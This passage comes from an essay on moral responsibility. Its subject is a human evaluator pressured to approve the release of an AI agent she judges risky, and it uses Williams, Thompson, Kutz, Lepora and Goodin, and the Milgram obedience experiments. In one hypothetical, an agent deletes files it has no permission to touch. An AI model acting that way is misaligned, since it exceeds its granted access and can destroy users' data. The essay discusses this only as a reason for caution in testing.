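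Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Given the facts in Williams's example, they would say George should obviously take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

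Philosophers call this the integrity objection. Williams uses "integrity" to mean that a person's actions should come from the commitments her life is built around, not that she should be honest or morally brave. Utilitarianism requires George to drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever other people's plans make dropping it useful, and Williams thinks nobody can treat her deepest commitments that way and still regard her actions as her own. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains, Williams does not claim that George would do wrong by taking the job.

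The replacement argument is stronger for the evaluator than for George because their commitments differ. George objects to making chemical weapons himself, which the job would require. The evaluator wants to protect users, and if the argument is right, signing does protect them. But if she became an evaluator to keep unsafe systems away from the public, it would be odd for her to spend her career approving them because the alternative was always slightly worse.

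Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can reply that George is indulging his scruples and that others will suffer for it. If his replacement develops a deadlier gas, George's refusal will not help the people who breathe it. Williams anticipates the charge of squeamishness and answers that it will persuade only someone who already views his own feelings as a utilitarian would. Other consequentialists, such as Peter Railton and Amartya Sen, try to count integrity as one of the goods to weigh. Williams thinks George has already lost the argument once he sees his commitments as one more item to weigh.

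The consequentialists seem right that integrity cannot always take priority. Williams himself discusses a traveller, Jim, who can save nineteen captives from execution by shooting a twentieth, whom the soldiers would otherwise kill along with the rest. Williams grudgingly supposes that Jim should shoot. But the evaluator's case is very different. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the captives are begging him to accept. The evaluator would be going against her own judgement for a gain of about a fifth of a percentage point, which she has calculated from guesses. If the form says that she considers the agent safe, she would also be making a false statement to the people who rely on it. So small and doubtful a gain seems unlikely to justify that.

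The arithmetic may also leave out a consequentialist reason to refuse. Glover (1975) points out in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Williams doubted that George's choice would influence anyone, since few people would hear of it, but the evaluator's colleagues would certainly hear of hers. If her refusal makes two of them a little more willing to refuse at the next launch, that could easily outweigh an extra 0.2% of risk on Monday.

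### The race between companies

AI companies apply a version of the replacement argument to one another. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to Coxon, staff at Anthropic understand the risks but believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so the best chance of building very powerful AI safely is for Anthropic to get there first. Marks also says that developers carry on partly because they think they are racing less responsible competitors, and partly because of commercial incentives.

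Any company in a race can justify staying in it by claiming to be more careful than its rivals. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, jokes that people founded xAI to stop Anthropic winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. If four companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. Each new company that enters to stop a rival also gives the others a reason to hurry. A company may be right that its rivals are less careful, but its claim is very weak evidence, because a reckless company would say the same.

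One way to test the argument is to ask what its users would do if their rivals slowed down. Suppose each of two companies believes that the chance of catastrophe is:

- 4% if both go slowly
- 10% if it races and its rival does not
- 12% if both race
- 16% if only its rival races.

If the rival races, racing too reduces the risk from 16% to 12%. But if the rival goes slowly, going slowly too reduces it from 10% to 4%. A company that cared only about safety would therefore race reluctantly and be eager for an agreement to slow down, provided it could check that the other side was complying. A company that passed up such an agreement would presumably be racing for some other reason, such as money.

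Some of those who stay pass this test. Marks was one of more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by Nolan's count, who signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Carlsmith supports global limits on building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. He does not think this means Anthropic should stop by itself, because some competitors say they would continue regardless. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race anyway, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

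Others doubt that taking part in the race is necessary. In *evhub's shortform*, Hubinger asked readers of the forum LessWrong what Anthropic should do differently. One replied that a company should be very sure it needs to speed up an arms race in order to do safety research before it does so, and thought it less than 50% likely that this was necessary.

Even if the race justifies the company's existence, it may not justify Monday's release. Suppose a rival is about to launch an agent with an 8% chance of causing serious harm. Releasing the evaluator's agent reduces that risk only by drawing users away from the rival. Suppose also that the rival's risk is proportional to its use, and that the evaluator's agent adds a 5% risk however many users it takes. If it takes half of the rival's users, the rival's risk falls to 4%, but the total rises to about 9%. Her company would have to take more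 than about five-eighths of the rival's users for the launch to make the public safer. She should also ask whether a two-week delay to fix the agent would lose the race.

### Deference and obedience

The arguments so far assume that the agent is as dangerous as the evaluator thinks. But she might have good reason to change her mind. Suppose a release board of senior engineers has read her report, seen evidence from other teams that she has not seen, and approved the launch. She could reasonably accept the board's judgement, just as a family doctor accepts a specialist's reading of a scan.

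How much the board's approval should change her estimate depends on how well the board distinguishes dangerous agents from safe ones. Suppose it approves 90% of the agents that would do no serious harm but only 20% of those that would. Her 5% estimate implies that 50 out of 1,000 agents like this one would cause serious harm. The board would approve 10 of those 50 and 855 of the 950 harmless ones. About 1.2% of the 865 approved agents would cause serious harm, so she should lower her estimate to roughly that. But if the board approves almost everything, say 95% of harmless agents and 90% of harmful ones, its approval should lower her estimate only to about 4.7%.

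She also needs to know what the board based its opinion on. If it approved the launch because it had misread her report as favourable, she would be deferring to a misunderstanding of her own work. Similarly, her three colleagues' signatures are good evidence that the agent is safe if each of them checked it independently, but worth little more than one signature if two of them signed because the first had.

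If she defers to the board, she signs because she now thinks the risk is lower, whereas if she obeys, she signs because the board told her to, though she still thinks the risk is 5%. People can easily mistake their own obedience for deference, so she might ask herself whether she would trust the board's opinion if it had no power over her career, and whether she would have deferred if she had thought the agent safe and the board had wanted to cancel the launch. If she would trust the board's judgement only when it agreed with her manager's, she is not really treating it as evidence.

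The evaluator can be right to sign even if she still feels that the agent is unsafe. A pilot flying through cloud may feel that the plane is level while the instruments show it turning, and he should trust the instruments even if the feeling never goes away. Similarly, the evaluator might say, "It still looks like 5% to me, but they know things I don't, and 1% is more likely to be right." She can sign on that basis if 1% is low enough for the harm in question. But if she still thinks the risk is 5% after taking the board's approval into account, she has no further reason to defer to the board.

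This often happens when the board has not addressed her specific concern. Suppose she found in a test that the agent sometimes deletes files it has no permission to touch. If the board shows her a new safeguard that prevents this, she has a reason to lower her estimate of the risk. If it tells her only that experienced people are comfortable with the launch, she has much less reason to, and she should ask whether they saw the test.

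Sometimes the board agrees that the risk is 5% but considers it acceptable. It may know more than she does about the agent's value to users, which could be a reason for her to reconsider. But expertise in AI doesn't entitle the board to accept a risk of death on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. If she still thinks the release is wrong, signing would be obedience, even though she and the board agree on every fact about the agent.

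Since the company wants her signature as an independent check, the evaluator should write down her own estimate before she hears the board's. If she later changes her estimate, she can record the new one beside the old one, with the evidence that changed her mind.

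## How blame is shared with managers, colleagues and the company

An executive set the launch for Monday, the evaluator's manager asked for her signature, and the company set her shares to vest only if she stayed two more months. Many people would say that those who created the pressure should carry the blame for what she did under it, and that her part was minor compared with theirs.

But nearly everyone else at the company can claim to be a minor figure too. The manager was passing on a date he had not set. The executive had not tested the agent and relied on the people who had. Each colleague who signed had checked only one part of the agent. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible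 for it.

Thompson prefers to ask whether each person's act helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. People usually blame whoever is at the top or the whole group, and Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. Blaming only the executive would clear an evaluator who knew more about the danger than he did, while blaming everyone equally would treat her like a colleague who had never heard of the 5%.

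In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson discusses excuses that people in organisations often give. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is true more often at work than in private life, because organisations can usually replace people. But if it excuses the evaluator, it also excuses every colleague who would have signed in her place, and nobody is responsible for the release. (The replacement argument is worded similarly, but it is meant to show that signing does less harm, which would justify signing rather than excuse it.) "I had no choice" usually means that a person did not choose her options. The evaluator couldn't move the launch date, but she could decline to sign, and it is fair to judge her on that choice.

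### What engineers say

Some engineers place responsibility on other people. For *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2019), Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich interviewed six senior software engineers and researchers about protecting users' privacy. Only two said they were responsible for it, and both said the opposite elsewhere in the interview. One remarked that "if I did not develop this system, somebody else will". Others pointed to users, colleagues or the companies that bought the code.

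More encouragingly, 63% of the 124 engineers in a companion survey felt responsible for privacy, and those in management felt more responsible than the rest. However, 52% of the engineers said they lacked the autonomy to build privacy controls into their systems. Bednar and colleagues also describe a 2011 study by Iván Szekely, who surveyed 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most said they would speak up if they disagreed with a decision about privacy, but would carry it out anyway. The evaluator would do much the same if she objected by email and then signed.

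These studies are about privacy, and engineers might feel more responsible for a system that could injure someone. Tricia Griffin's interviews with more than 40 AI developers are closer to the evaluator's situation. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* reports that she found developers know they are making ethical choices, but compartmentalise. She thinks developers go along with a project more easily when they can each say they built only a small piece of it. Griffin would hold companies or their chief executives legally responsible, while still expecting developers to account for their own choices.

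### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Griffin's division of responsibility makes sense because one person's blame need not shrink when another's grows. Legal compensation is different. If the agent's users lose $1 million and the company repays all of it, the evaluator owes them no more money. Some philosophers use the term "pie fallacy" for the mistake of treating blame like a pie, where a bigger slice for the manager leaves a smaller one for the evaluator.

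Each person who approves a bad release can be fully to blame for it, even when others approve it too. If a fixed amount of blame were divided equally among the signers, an evaluator whose signature alone was enough for approval could cut her blame to a quarter by persuading three friends to sign as well. She would then be less to blame because she had drawn more people into the wrong. Similarly, if two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, both are fully guilty of murder.

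The manager's conduct can affect how much the evaluator is to blame, but only through its effect on her. If he lied to her about the test results, she knew less, and if he terrified her, she may have had less control. Otherwise, his bad behaviour doesn't change how much she is to blame. Suppose the launch had to be on Monday because a storm had closed the only data centre that could run the agent later in the week. Nobody would be to blame for the pressure, but she would face the same deadline and stand to lose the same shares, so her excuse would be just as good. If it turned out that a ruthless manager had invented the storm, he would be much more to blame, but she would be no less to blame than if the storm had been real.

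Philosophers disagree about whether a person is less responsible when her act needed other people's acts to have its effect. If the company requires four signatures, the evaluator's signature alone could not have released the system. But any one of the four people could have stopped the release by refusing to sign. The company presumably requires four signatures to get four chances to catch a mistake, and making each signer only a quarter as responsible would defeat that purpose.

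If blame is not a fixed sum, it also need not add up to the size of the harm. A carelessly dropped cigarette can burn down a town, and we don't have to find someone whose carelessness was as bad as the fire. Thompson observes that after a disaster, the faults of everyone involved may seem too small, even when added together, to match the damage. In such cases, there may be no missing blame to assign. Still, an organisation in which everyone is a little at fault may have nobody whose job it is to prevent the next disaster.

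### Complicity

Complicity means responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong done mainly by others. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for such a wrong even if their own contribution made no difference. He gives the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. So many aircraft took part that a single airman could say he had no effect on the number of deaths. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, there would be something morally wrong with an airman who therefore did not care what had happened. An airman should feel regret and examine his own part in the bombing, in a way that someone at home in Iowa need not.

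Kutz concludes that a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally takes part in their wrongdoing. The evaluator signed as her part in Monday's release, so on this view she is accountable for the release even if the company would have gone ahead without her. She is not necessarily as much to blame as the executive.

Atenasio (2018) objects in *Co-responsibility for Individualists* that prominent intention-based theories give no compelling reason to hold participants responsible for what other group members do. Suppose we vary the case so that one of the evaluator's colleagues secretly faked a test. The evaluator intended to take part in the release, and the fake test was part of it, but it seems unfair to hold her responsible for a fraud she could not have known about. Kutz could reply that she took part in a release and not in a fraud. That sounds right, but it makes her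 responsibility depend on what she knew as well as on her intention to take part.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give a more detailed account based on what each person contributes. In a summary of the book, Lepora distinguishes accomplices from co-principals, who carry out a wrong together and are each fully responsible for it. An accomplice contributes in a secondary way to a wrong that someone else commits. Someone whose involvement could not have any causal effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong after it is over, may not be complicit at all.

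The evaluator is close to the line between an accomplice and a co-principal. She is a co-principal if the four people who sign decide together whether to release the agent, and an accomplice if the executive decides and the signatures only allow the release to go ahead. The comparison below assumes she is an accomplice, which is the more favourable reading for her.

The notes in *What is complicity?* set out how Lepora and Goodin grade an accomplice's blame. It depends on:

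- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible she is for her own act, given how voluntary it was and what she knew
- how much her act contributes, including how central it is, how close it is to the wrong, whether she could reverse it and whether she helped plan the wrong
- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

A bank teller who is coerced into helping with a robbery is complicit in it but not to blame, because she is not responsible for her act. Someone can be to blame for helping with a wrong without sharing any of the wrongdoer's purposes.

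### Three people on one release

Suppose the executive set the launch date in the spring to meet a sales target and on Thursday read a summary that mentioned the 5%. On Monday, a deployment engineer runs the script that puts the agent online. She has seen the four signatures but not the test results.

| | Executive | Evaluator | Deployment engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about the 5% | Yes, from a summary | Yes, from her own tests | No |
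| Necessary to the release | Yes, he could have postponed it | Yes, under the company's rule | No, a colleague could have run the script |
| Helped plan it | Yes | No | No |
| Could reverse her or his part | Yes, at any time | Yes, until Monday | Yes, by taking the agent offline |
| Wanted to launch on time despite the risk | Yes | Only to keep her shares and avoid trouble | No, she did not know there was a risk |

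The executive is most to blame. He knew the danger and planned the release, and he could have moved the date with one email. Thompson similarly argues that an executive who neglected his duty can legitimately be named as one of the most important causes of an oil spill, even if his failures contributed less to it than the mistakes of workers on the rig.

The evaluator is less to blame than the executive because she did not plan the release and had more to fear from stopping it. But she understood the danger better than he did, and stopping unsafe releases was her job. The deployment engineer put the agent in front of users, which was the act closest to the harm, but she is hardly to blame because she had good reason to think the agent was safe.

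That reason came partly from the evaluator's signature. So by signing, she removed an obstacle to the release and also made it less likely that anyone else would object.

If a colleague sends the deployment engineer the test results on Sunday night, she becomes the last person who can stop the launch. She can fairly say that approving releases isn't her job, since nobody can recheck everyone else's work, but she could wait an hour and ask about the 5%. If she runs the script without asking, her share of the blame is much closer to the evaluator's than if she had never seen the results.

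The executive would not have a much better excuse if he had told his staff never to send him test results. Thompson points out that ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive can be blamed if he knows that people with strong incentives to finish quickly are more likely to compromise on safety, even if he cannot foresee exactly who will make a mistake.

### Choices made before the launch

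The evaluator may also be to blame for choices she made before Friday. Taking or keeping the job can be reasonable even if she knew that the company puts pressure on its evaluators, but making no plan for how to refuse is harder to defend. If she panicked on Friday, that may excuse her signature, but she was calm on Tuesday and could have prepared then.

In *Situationism and Agency*, Mele and Shepherd describe implementation intentions, a kind of preparation that often works. To form one, a person decides exactly when, where and how to do something they already mean to do. In one study, 29% of people took 20 minutes of vigorous exercise in the following week. Telling people about heart disease and encouraging them to exercise raised the figure to only 39%, but it rose to 91% when they also formed implementation intentions. A review of 94 tests found that such plans had a medium-to-large effect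 on whether people achieved their goals.

The evaluator could have decided, "If my estimate is above 1% on Thursday night, I will email my refusal before Friday's meeting." Mele and Shepherd also cite evidence that people can counteract gender bias in hiring by choosing their criteria before they learn the candidates' gender. Similarly, before she learns the launch date, the evaluator could write down how much risk she will accept.

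But exercising for 20 minutes does not require anyone to displease a manager, and Mele and Shepherd admit that plans which work against weak contrary motives may fail against strong ones. They do not claim that plans would have solved the problem in the classic experiments on situations, and they know of no direct evidence that learning about the bystander effect makes people more likely to help in an emergency. So an evaluator who made no plan neglected an easy precaution that might have helped, which is a real fault but a fairly small one compared with knowingly approving a dangerous agent.

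Failing to prepare is also a fault only if the evaluator could have foreseen the pressure. If her company had always given evaluators as long as they wanted, and a new manager announced the deadline on Friday morning, she had no reason to prepare. An evaluator in her first month may not know what launches are like either. But if executives have to anticipate the usual kinds of mistake, an evaluator who has been through five launches should anticipate the usual kinds of pressure, even if she did not foresee this particular meeting.

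Gradual pressure is harder to deal with. Suppose the evaluator approved an agent with a 1% risk last year, then one with 2%, then one with 3.5%. She would have refused at once if the first agent had carried a 5% risk, but each step was small, and each signature made the next seem more normal. A written limit of 1% would have helped, because it would have stayed fixed as the risk rose. The limit would not help if the pressure affected her estimates instead, so that she gradually stopped counting certain failures and every agent seemed to stay under it. She would then need a colleague to check her estimates, and she might not realise this. If she could not reasonably have noticed the change, we cannot blame her for failing to prevent it. In the original case, though, she still puts the risk at 5% on Friday and knows what that means.

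Executives usually have more time and power than evaluators to prevent this sort of pressure. Thompson argues that people with the knowledge and authority to fix a flawed process can be responsible for the resulting harm if they don't. He recommends giving named people the job of watching for such flaws, so that it is clear whom to blame if they do nothing. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends there. At the evaluator's company, someone in this role might ask why the people who approve launches can lose shares by refusing.

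Blaming the process should not excuse everyone involved. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for choosing not to judge individual officials. He thinks an inquiry must identify individuals' mistakes to separate them from faults in the organisation. If the evaluator's company changes its approval form after an accident without asking why four people signed the old one, they may sign the new one for the same reasons.

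### Who is in a position to blame her

Even if the evaluator is to blame, some people may not be in a position to blame her, or, as philosophers put it, may lack standing. Her manager seems to lack it because he pressed her to sign. Hypocrites often lack it too. In *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, Isserow gives the example of Jack, who would seem to have no standing to blame Gerald for being rude to a barista if Jack has been rude to baristas himself. Some philosophers say Jack's blame would be hypocritical even if he had never been rude, so long as he would have been rude in Gerald's situation.

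Piovarchy applies this idea to the obedient subjects in Milgram's shock experiments. The argument is separate from Piovarchy's test for impaired capacity, and it assumes the subjects were to blame. Since they had so little to lose by refusing, they were apparently not committed enough to the values that condemn what they did. Other researchers have replicated the results well, which suggests that most of us would probably have done the same for similar reasons, and so we lack the necessary commitment too. Piovarchy concludes that at least 80% of us have no standing to blame the obedient subjects.

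If a similar argument applies to AI companies, many of their outside critics may not be in a position to blame evaluators who sign. Suppose again that 70 out of 100 evaluators sign under a deadline. A critic who is no braver than the average evaluator would probably have signed too, and feeling sure that she would have refused is poor evidence that she would have. Someone who has refused in a similar position has much better evidence. So a former evaluator who gave up her shares may be able to blame those who signed, even when a journalist or a professor cannot.

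But Piovarchy's argument depends on Milgram's subjects having had very little to lose by refusing. The evaluator might lose her job or a lot of money. A critic who would have signed to avoid these losses may still care a good deal about users' safety, so it is less clear that the critic lacks standing to blame the evaluator. The threat of these losses also makes the evaluator less to blame.

It is also doubtful that everyone who would have signed the form loses the right to complain. Suppose the agent injures a user who would have signed it in the evaluator's place. It would be strange to tell him that he may not resent what the evaluator did to him. Perhaps the argument limits complaints by bystanders more than complaints by victims.

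Critics without standing can still say that the release was wrong and that the evaluator should not have signed. They can also demand better rules from the company or help the next person who wants to refuse. But they should not treat her with contempt, as though they would obviously have done better. Their lack of standing doesn't excuse her. If the agent injures someone, she owes that person an apology even if all her critics would have signed.

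## What the obedience experiments show about the ability to refuse

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary people would give a stranger what appeared to be dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to. In the best-known versions of his experiment most of them did, although they had very little to lose by walking out. Philosophers cite this result both to excuse people who act under pressure and to blame them. It shows that refusal is rarer than most people expect. Whether the obedient subjects were able to refuse is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from lesser-known versions of the experiment.

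### The procedure and the two baseline figures

*The Obedience Experiments* describes a typical session at Yale University. A volunteer met an experimenter and a second man, who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". The experimenter attached electrodes to the learner in the next room, then sat the teacher at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450. The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words and was told to give a shock for each mistake, 15 volts stronger than the last. The learner never received a shock, though the teacher had felt a real 45-volt sample.

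In one standard version, the learner yelped at 75 volts, demanded his release at 150, stopped answering at 300 and made no sound from 345 onwards. When the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Milgram counted a teacher as disobedient if he still refused after the fourth phrase, and as obedient if he gave the 450-volt shock three times.

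Writers quote Milgram's obedience rate as either 65% or 62.5% because they are describing different versions of the experiment. In his first published version, "remote", the learner only pounded on the wall, and 26 of 40 subjects (65%) obeyed to the end. In the "voice-feedback" version, subjects could hear the learner's protests, and 25 of 40 (62.5%) obeyed to the end. In a later version, the learner also mentioned a heart condition, and 26 of 40 subjects obeyed to the end.

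*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that the 62.5% obedience rate was 500 times what psychiatrists had predicted after reading the procedure.

Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment and found that 323 of 740 subjects, or 43.6%, continued to the maximum shock, so it is misleading to say that two-thirds of people obey. We can't learn much about human nature from that 43.6% average either, because Milgram designed many of the versions to raise or lower obedience. The differences between versions are more useful because they show which circumstances make refusing easier.

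### The versions closest to a release meeting

In the standard versions, 25 or 26 people out of 40 obeyed. These are the results when Milgram changed one feature of the situation:

| What was different | Subjects who obeyed to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter gave his orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Another teacher pressed the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
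| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0 of 20 |
| The teacher chose the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The telephone result suggests that much of the pressure comes from having to defy someone face to face. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes a comparison across versions of Milgram's experiment that supports this. On average, 54.61% of subjects obeyed when they could stop only by starting a clash with the experimenter, compared with 11.25% when they could stop without one. These figures support the earlier suggestion that an evaluator who can't say no in a meeting may still be able to do so by email.

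Colleagues who refused changed obedience more than colleagues who encouraged it. When two people refused, obedience fell to 10%, but when two people urged the teacher to carry on, it rose only to 72.5%. In the pooled analysis by Haslam and colleagues, pressure to disobey had a strong effect, while the effect of pressure to obey fell just short of statistical significance. So the evaluator's colleagues may have added less to the pressure on Friday by signing than she thinks. She would probably have found refusing much easier if two of them had refused first, and her own refusal might help whoever the manager asks next.

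Most jobs at an AI company resemble the version of the experiment in which the subject read out the words and another teacher gave the shocks. Only three of the 40 subjects refused to take part. Engineers who prepare data or maintain servers are also one step away from any harm, and may well hardly ever refuse. The evaluator is one step away too, although the release needs her sign-off.

When two experimenters disagreed in front of the subject, one telling him to continue and the other to stop, nobody continued. Haslam and colleagues give a higher count, 4 out of 20, because they use a second part of the session. They thought the first part, which ended at 150 volts, gave some subjects no chance to defy the experimenter. On either count, most people stopped once someone in authority wanted them to. An evaluator whose head of safety openly opposes a launch is in a similar position, and a company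 that wanted its evaluators to refuse could have them report to someone with no interest in the launch date. With only 20 subjects, though, the size of the effect is uncertain. A dispute between managers over whether a risk is 1% or 5% would also be less stark than one over whether to keep shocking a screaming man.

When subjects chose the voltage themselves, 95% stayed below 150 volts. Most people in the other versions therefore gave severe shocks because of the experimenter's orders, not because they enjoyed it. The orders, like the deadline that raised the invented evaluators' signatures from 10 to 70, may have worked either by impairing people or by giving them something to avoid.

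Milgram's version with friends and relatives helps distinguish these possibilities because it kept the orders the same and changed who was at risk. He never published it, and none of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues checked discusses its result. If the two groups of subjects were otherwise alike, about 62 of every 100 people would obey when the learner was a stranger, and 15 would obey when he was a friend or relative. At least 47 of those 62 would therefore have refused if the learner had been a friend or relative. It is hard to say that the experimenter's orders made these people unable to refuse.

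This evidence is limited because the sample was only twenty people, and hearing a friend scream might give someone a strength to refuse that he would lack with a stranger. Subjects may also have been less likely to suspect a friend of acting. Still, this experiment comes closest in the series to directly testing the ability to refuse, and it counts against fully excusing most of those who obeyed.

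### Later tests

Researchers cannot ethically repeat the full experiment. In Milgram's version with the heart condition, 33 of the 40 subjects went past 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demanded to stop, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went on to the end. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore tested 70 adults and stopped at 150 volts. According to *The Psychologist*, 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. If 79% of those willing to continue had gone on to 450 volts, about 55% of the whole group would have obeyed fully, but nobody knows whether people today would behave the same way after 150 volts.

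Burger also had some subjects watch another person refuse, and to his surprise they obeyed as often as the rest. In Milgram's experiment, by contrast, obedience fell when subjects saw two people refuse. One person's refusal may be easier to dismiss than two, or Burger's sessions may have ended too early for the example to have an effect, since Milgram's rebels withdrew as the learner's protests grew. An engineer who refuses alone cannot assume that her colleagues will follow.

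Obedience was higher still in Poland, where Doliński and colleagues ran a shortened version in 2015 and published the results in 2017. Acento's *Las lecciones del estudio Milgram, el perturbador experimento sobre la obediencia ciega* reports that 90% of their subjects obeyed to the last switch, which was again well below Milgram's maximum shock.

In their 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski had 40 people spend about eight minutes teaching the learner before they tested him, while another 40 only tested him. Of those who had taught him, 31 went on to the tenth and last switch, at 150 volts, compared with 36 of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but those who had taught him also needed more prompting to continue, and the difference in prompting was statistically significant.

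The instructions matter more for excuses than the difference between the groups. The researchers told every subject at least three times, once in writing, that they could leave at any time and keep their pay. Most obeyed anyway. A line in an AI company's staff handbook saying "any evaluator may decline to sign" is unlikely to change much by itself, but it makes it harder for an evaluator to claim that she thought she had no choice.

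In their pooled analysis, Haslam and colleagues identified eight features of the situation that predicted obedience. The most powerful was whether the experimenter explicitly ordered subjects to increase the shocks. When he did, 49% went to 450 volts, compared with 12% when he left the level to them. The prestige of the setting made no reliable difference, although textbooks often say that it did. In a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 subjects obeyed. However, Milgram did not plan his versions of the experiment as a systematic set, and several features varied in only one of them. The analysis can't separate the effect of having a friend as the learner, for instance, from anything else unusual about those 20 sessions.

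If explicit orders matter this much, how much the evaluator is to blame depends partly on the exact words the manager used on Friday. "I need your signature by five" puts more pressure on her than "It's your call". If he said "It's your call" and she signed anyway, pressure is a weaker excuse.

### Milgram's "agentic state"

Milgram's own explanation is the one that best supports an excuse. He thought that people who enter a system of authority can pass into an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for their actions. He concluded that people who say they were only doing their duty are often describing their state of mind honestly. If the agentic state really suspends a person's own judgement, it damages their normative competence and therefore excuses them.

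Some subjects do describe something like this. WFAE's *Taking A Closer Look At Milgram's Shocking Obedience Study* (2013) quotes the subject Bill Menold, who said that quitting never occurred to him and described "not really being able to think clearly". But he also said that he could have walked out.

Brain scans may also offer some support. iefimerida's *Το διάσημο πείραμα του Μίλγκραμ ξανά* describes research by Emilie Caspar, whose subjects gave real but tolerable shocks. Brain regions linked to empathy and guilt were less active when subjects followed orders than when they chose freely. This shows that people respond less to a victim when they are under orders, but not that they cannot respond.

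Much of what Milgram's subjects did is hard to reconcile with the idea that their will was suspended. Many of them argued, and people who object and try to get out of a task still have their own judgement. *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side' may actually show how to keep*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that the sociologist Matthew Hollander studied recordings of more than 100 subjects and found that those who finally complied had resisted in some of the same ways as those who refused.

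Milgram also asked subjects to divide responsibility for the shocks between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Obedient subjects gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. If they had seen themselves as mere instruments, they should have given him most of it. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that subjects answered afterwards, when they had had time to feel guilty, and may have felt differently while giving the shocks. That is possible, but then the answers can't be evidence for the agentic state either.

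Critics also note that the first three of the experimenter's four phrases, which are closer to requests, usually worked, while the fourth, the only outright order, always led to a refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from someone in authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth phrase provoked subjects because it contradicted an earlier promise that they could leave. Both points seem reasonable. Only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth phrase, so their reaction may not show how others would have reacted. But a subject who remembers the promise, sees that the experimenter has broken it and walks out is plainly thinking for himself.

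Grzyb and Dolinski describe the subjects as caught between two things they wanted to avoid, hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter. This suggests they were people facing an unpleasant choice rather than mere instruments. If so, their excuse depends on how much they could fairly have been asked to bear, and a few minutes of embarrassment is not much to ask when a man next door may be dying. The pressure could still reduce their blame a little.

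### Helping a cause

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject the idea that people obey blindly. (This Haslam is not the first author of the pooled analysis.) They argue that people do harm because they identify with an authority and believe in its cause, which in Milgram's laboratory was science. Psychologists call this account engaged followership. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Haslam and Reicher stress that such authorities present vicious acts as virtuous.

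This explanation weakens the excuse, because someone who acts for a cause she believes in is acting on her own values. Talbert and Wolfendale would say that her action shows what she cares about. She might still have been misled about whether the cause was good. An evaluator who signs because she believes in her company's mission has not been overpowered by her manager, though she may have a reason to offer as a justification.

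Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* describes the main evidence. Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith asked 32 academic psychologists and 96 students to read descriptions of 15 versions of the experiment and rate how far each would lead subjects to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was high in the versions that scored high for the experimenter and low in those that scored high for the learner. But the ratings come from people imagining the experiment decades later, and the researchers admit that the method is unorthodox. Grzyb and Dolinski add that for the version with the heart condition, the psychologists rated identification with the learner higher, though obedience in that version was among the highest.

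Recent work on Milgram's recordings creates a further difficulty. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports an analysis of 136 sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. For each shock the teacher was supposed to complete five steps:

1. Read out the question.
2. Judge the answer.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct answer.

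No fully obedient subject followed this procedure throughout. These subjects broke it in 48.4% of their sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Subjects who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of theirs. Part of the gap may exist because violations were rare early in the sessions and people who quit had fewer late sequences. But that does not explain why the obedient subjects broke the procedure so often, since someone devoted to a study of memory would presumably want the learner to hear the questions.

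Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter coerced people by staying silent while the experiment's rules collapsed, which left them trapped with nothing to do but press switches. If that is right, the subjects have a better excuse than Haslam and Reicher allow. But the tapes record only what people said and did. Subjects who read the questions aloud over the learner's screams could have been panicking or trying not to listen to him, and only panic suggests impairment. Similarly, an evaluator who stops opening incident reports as the launch gets closer may be overwhelmed, or may prefer not to know what the reports contain.

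### Doubting the harm

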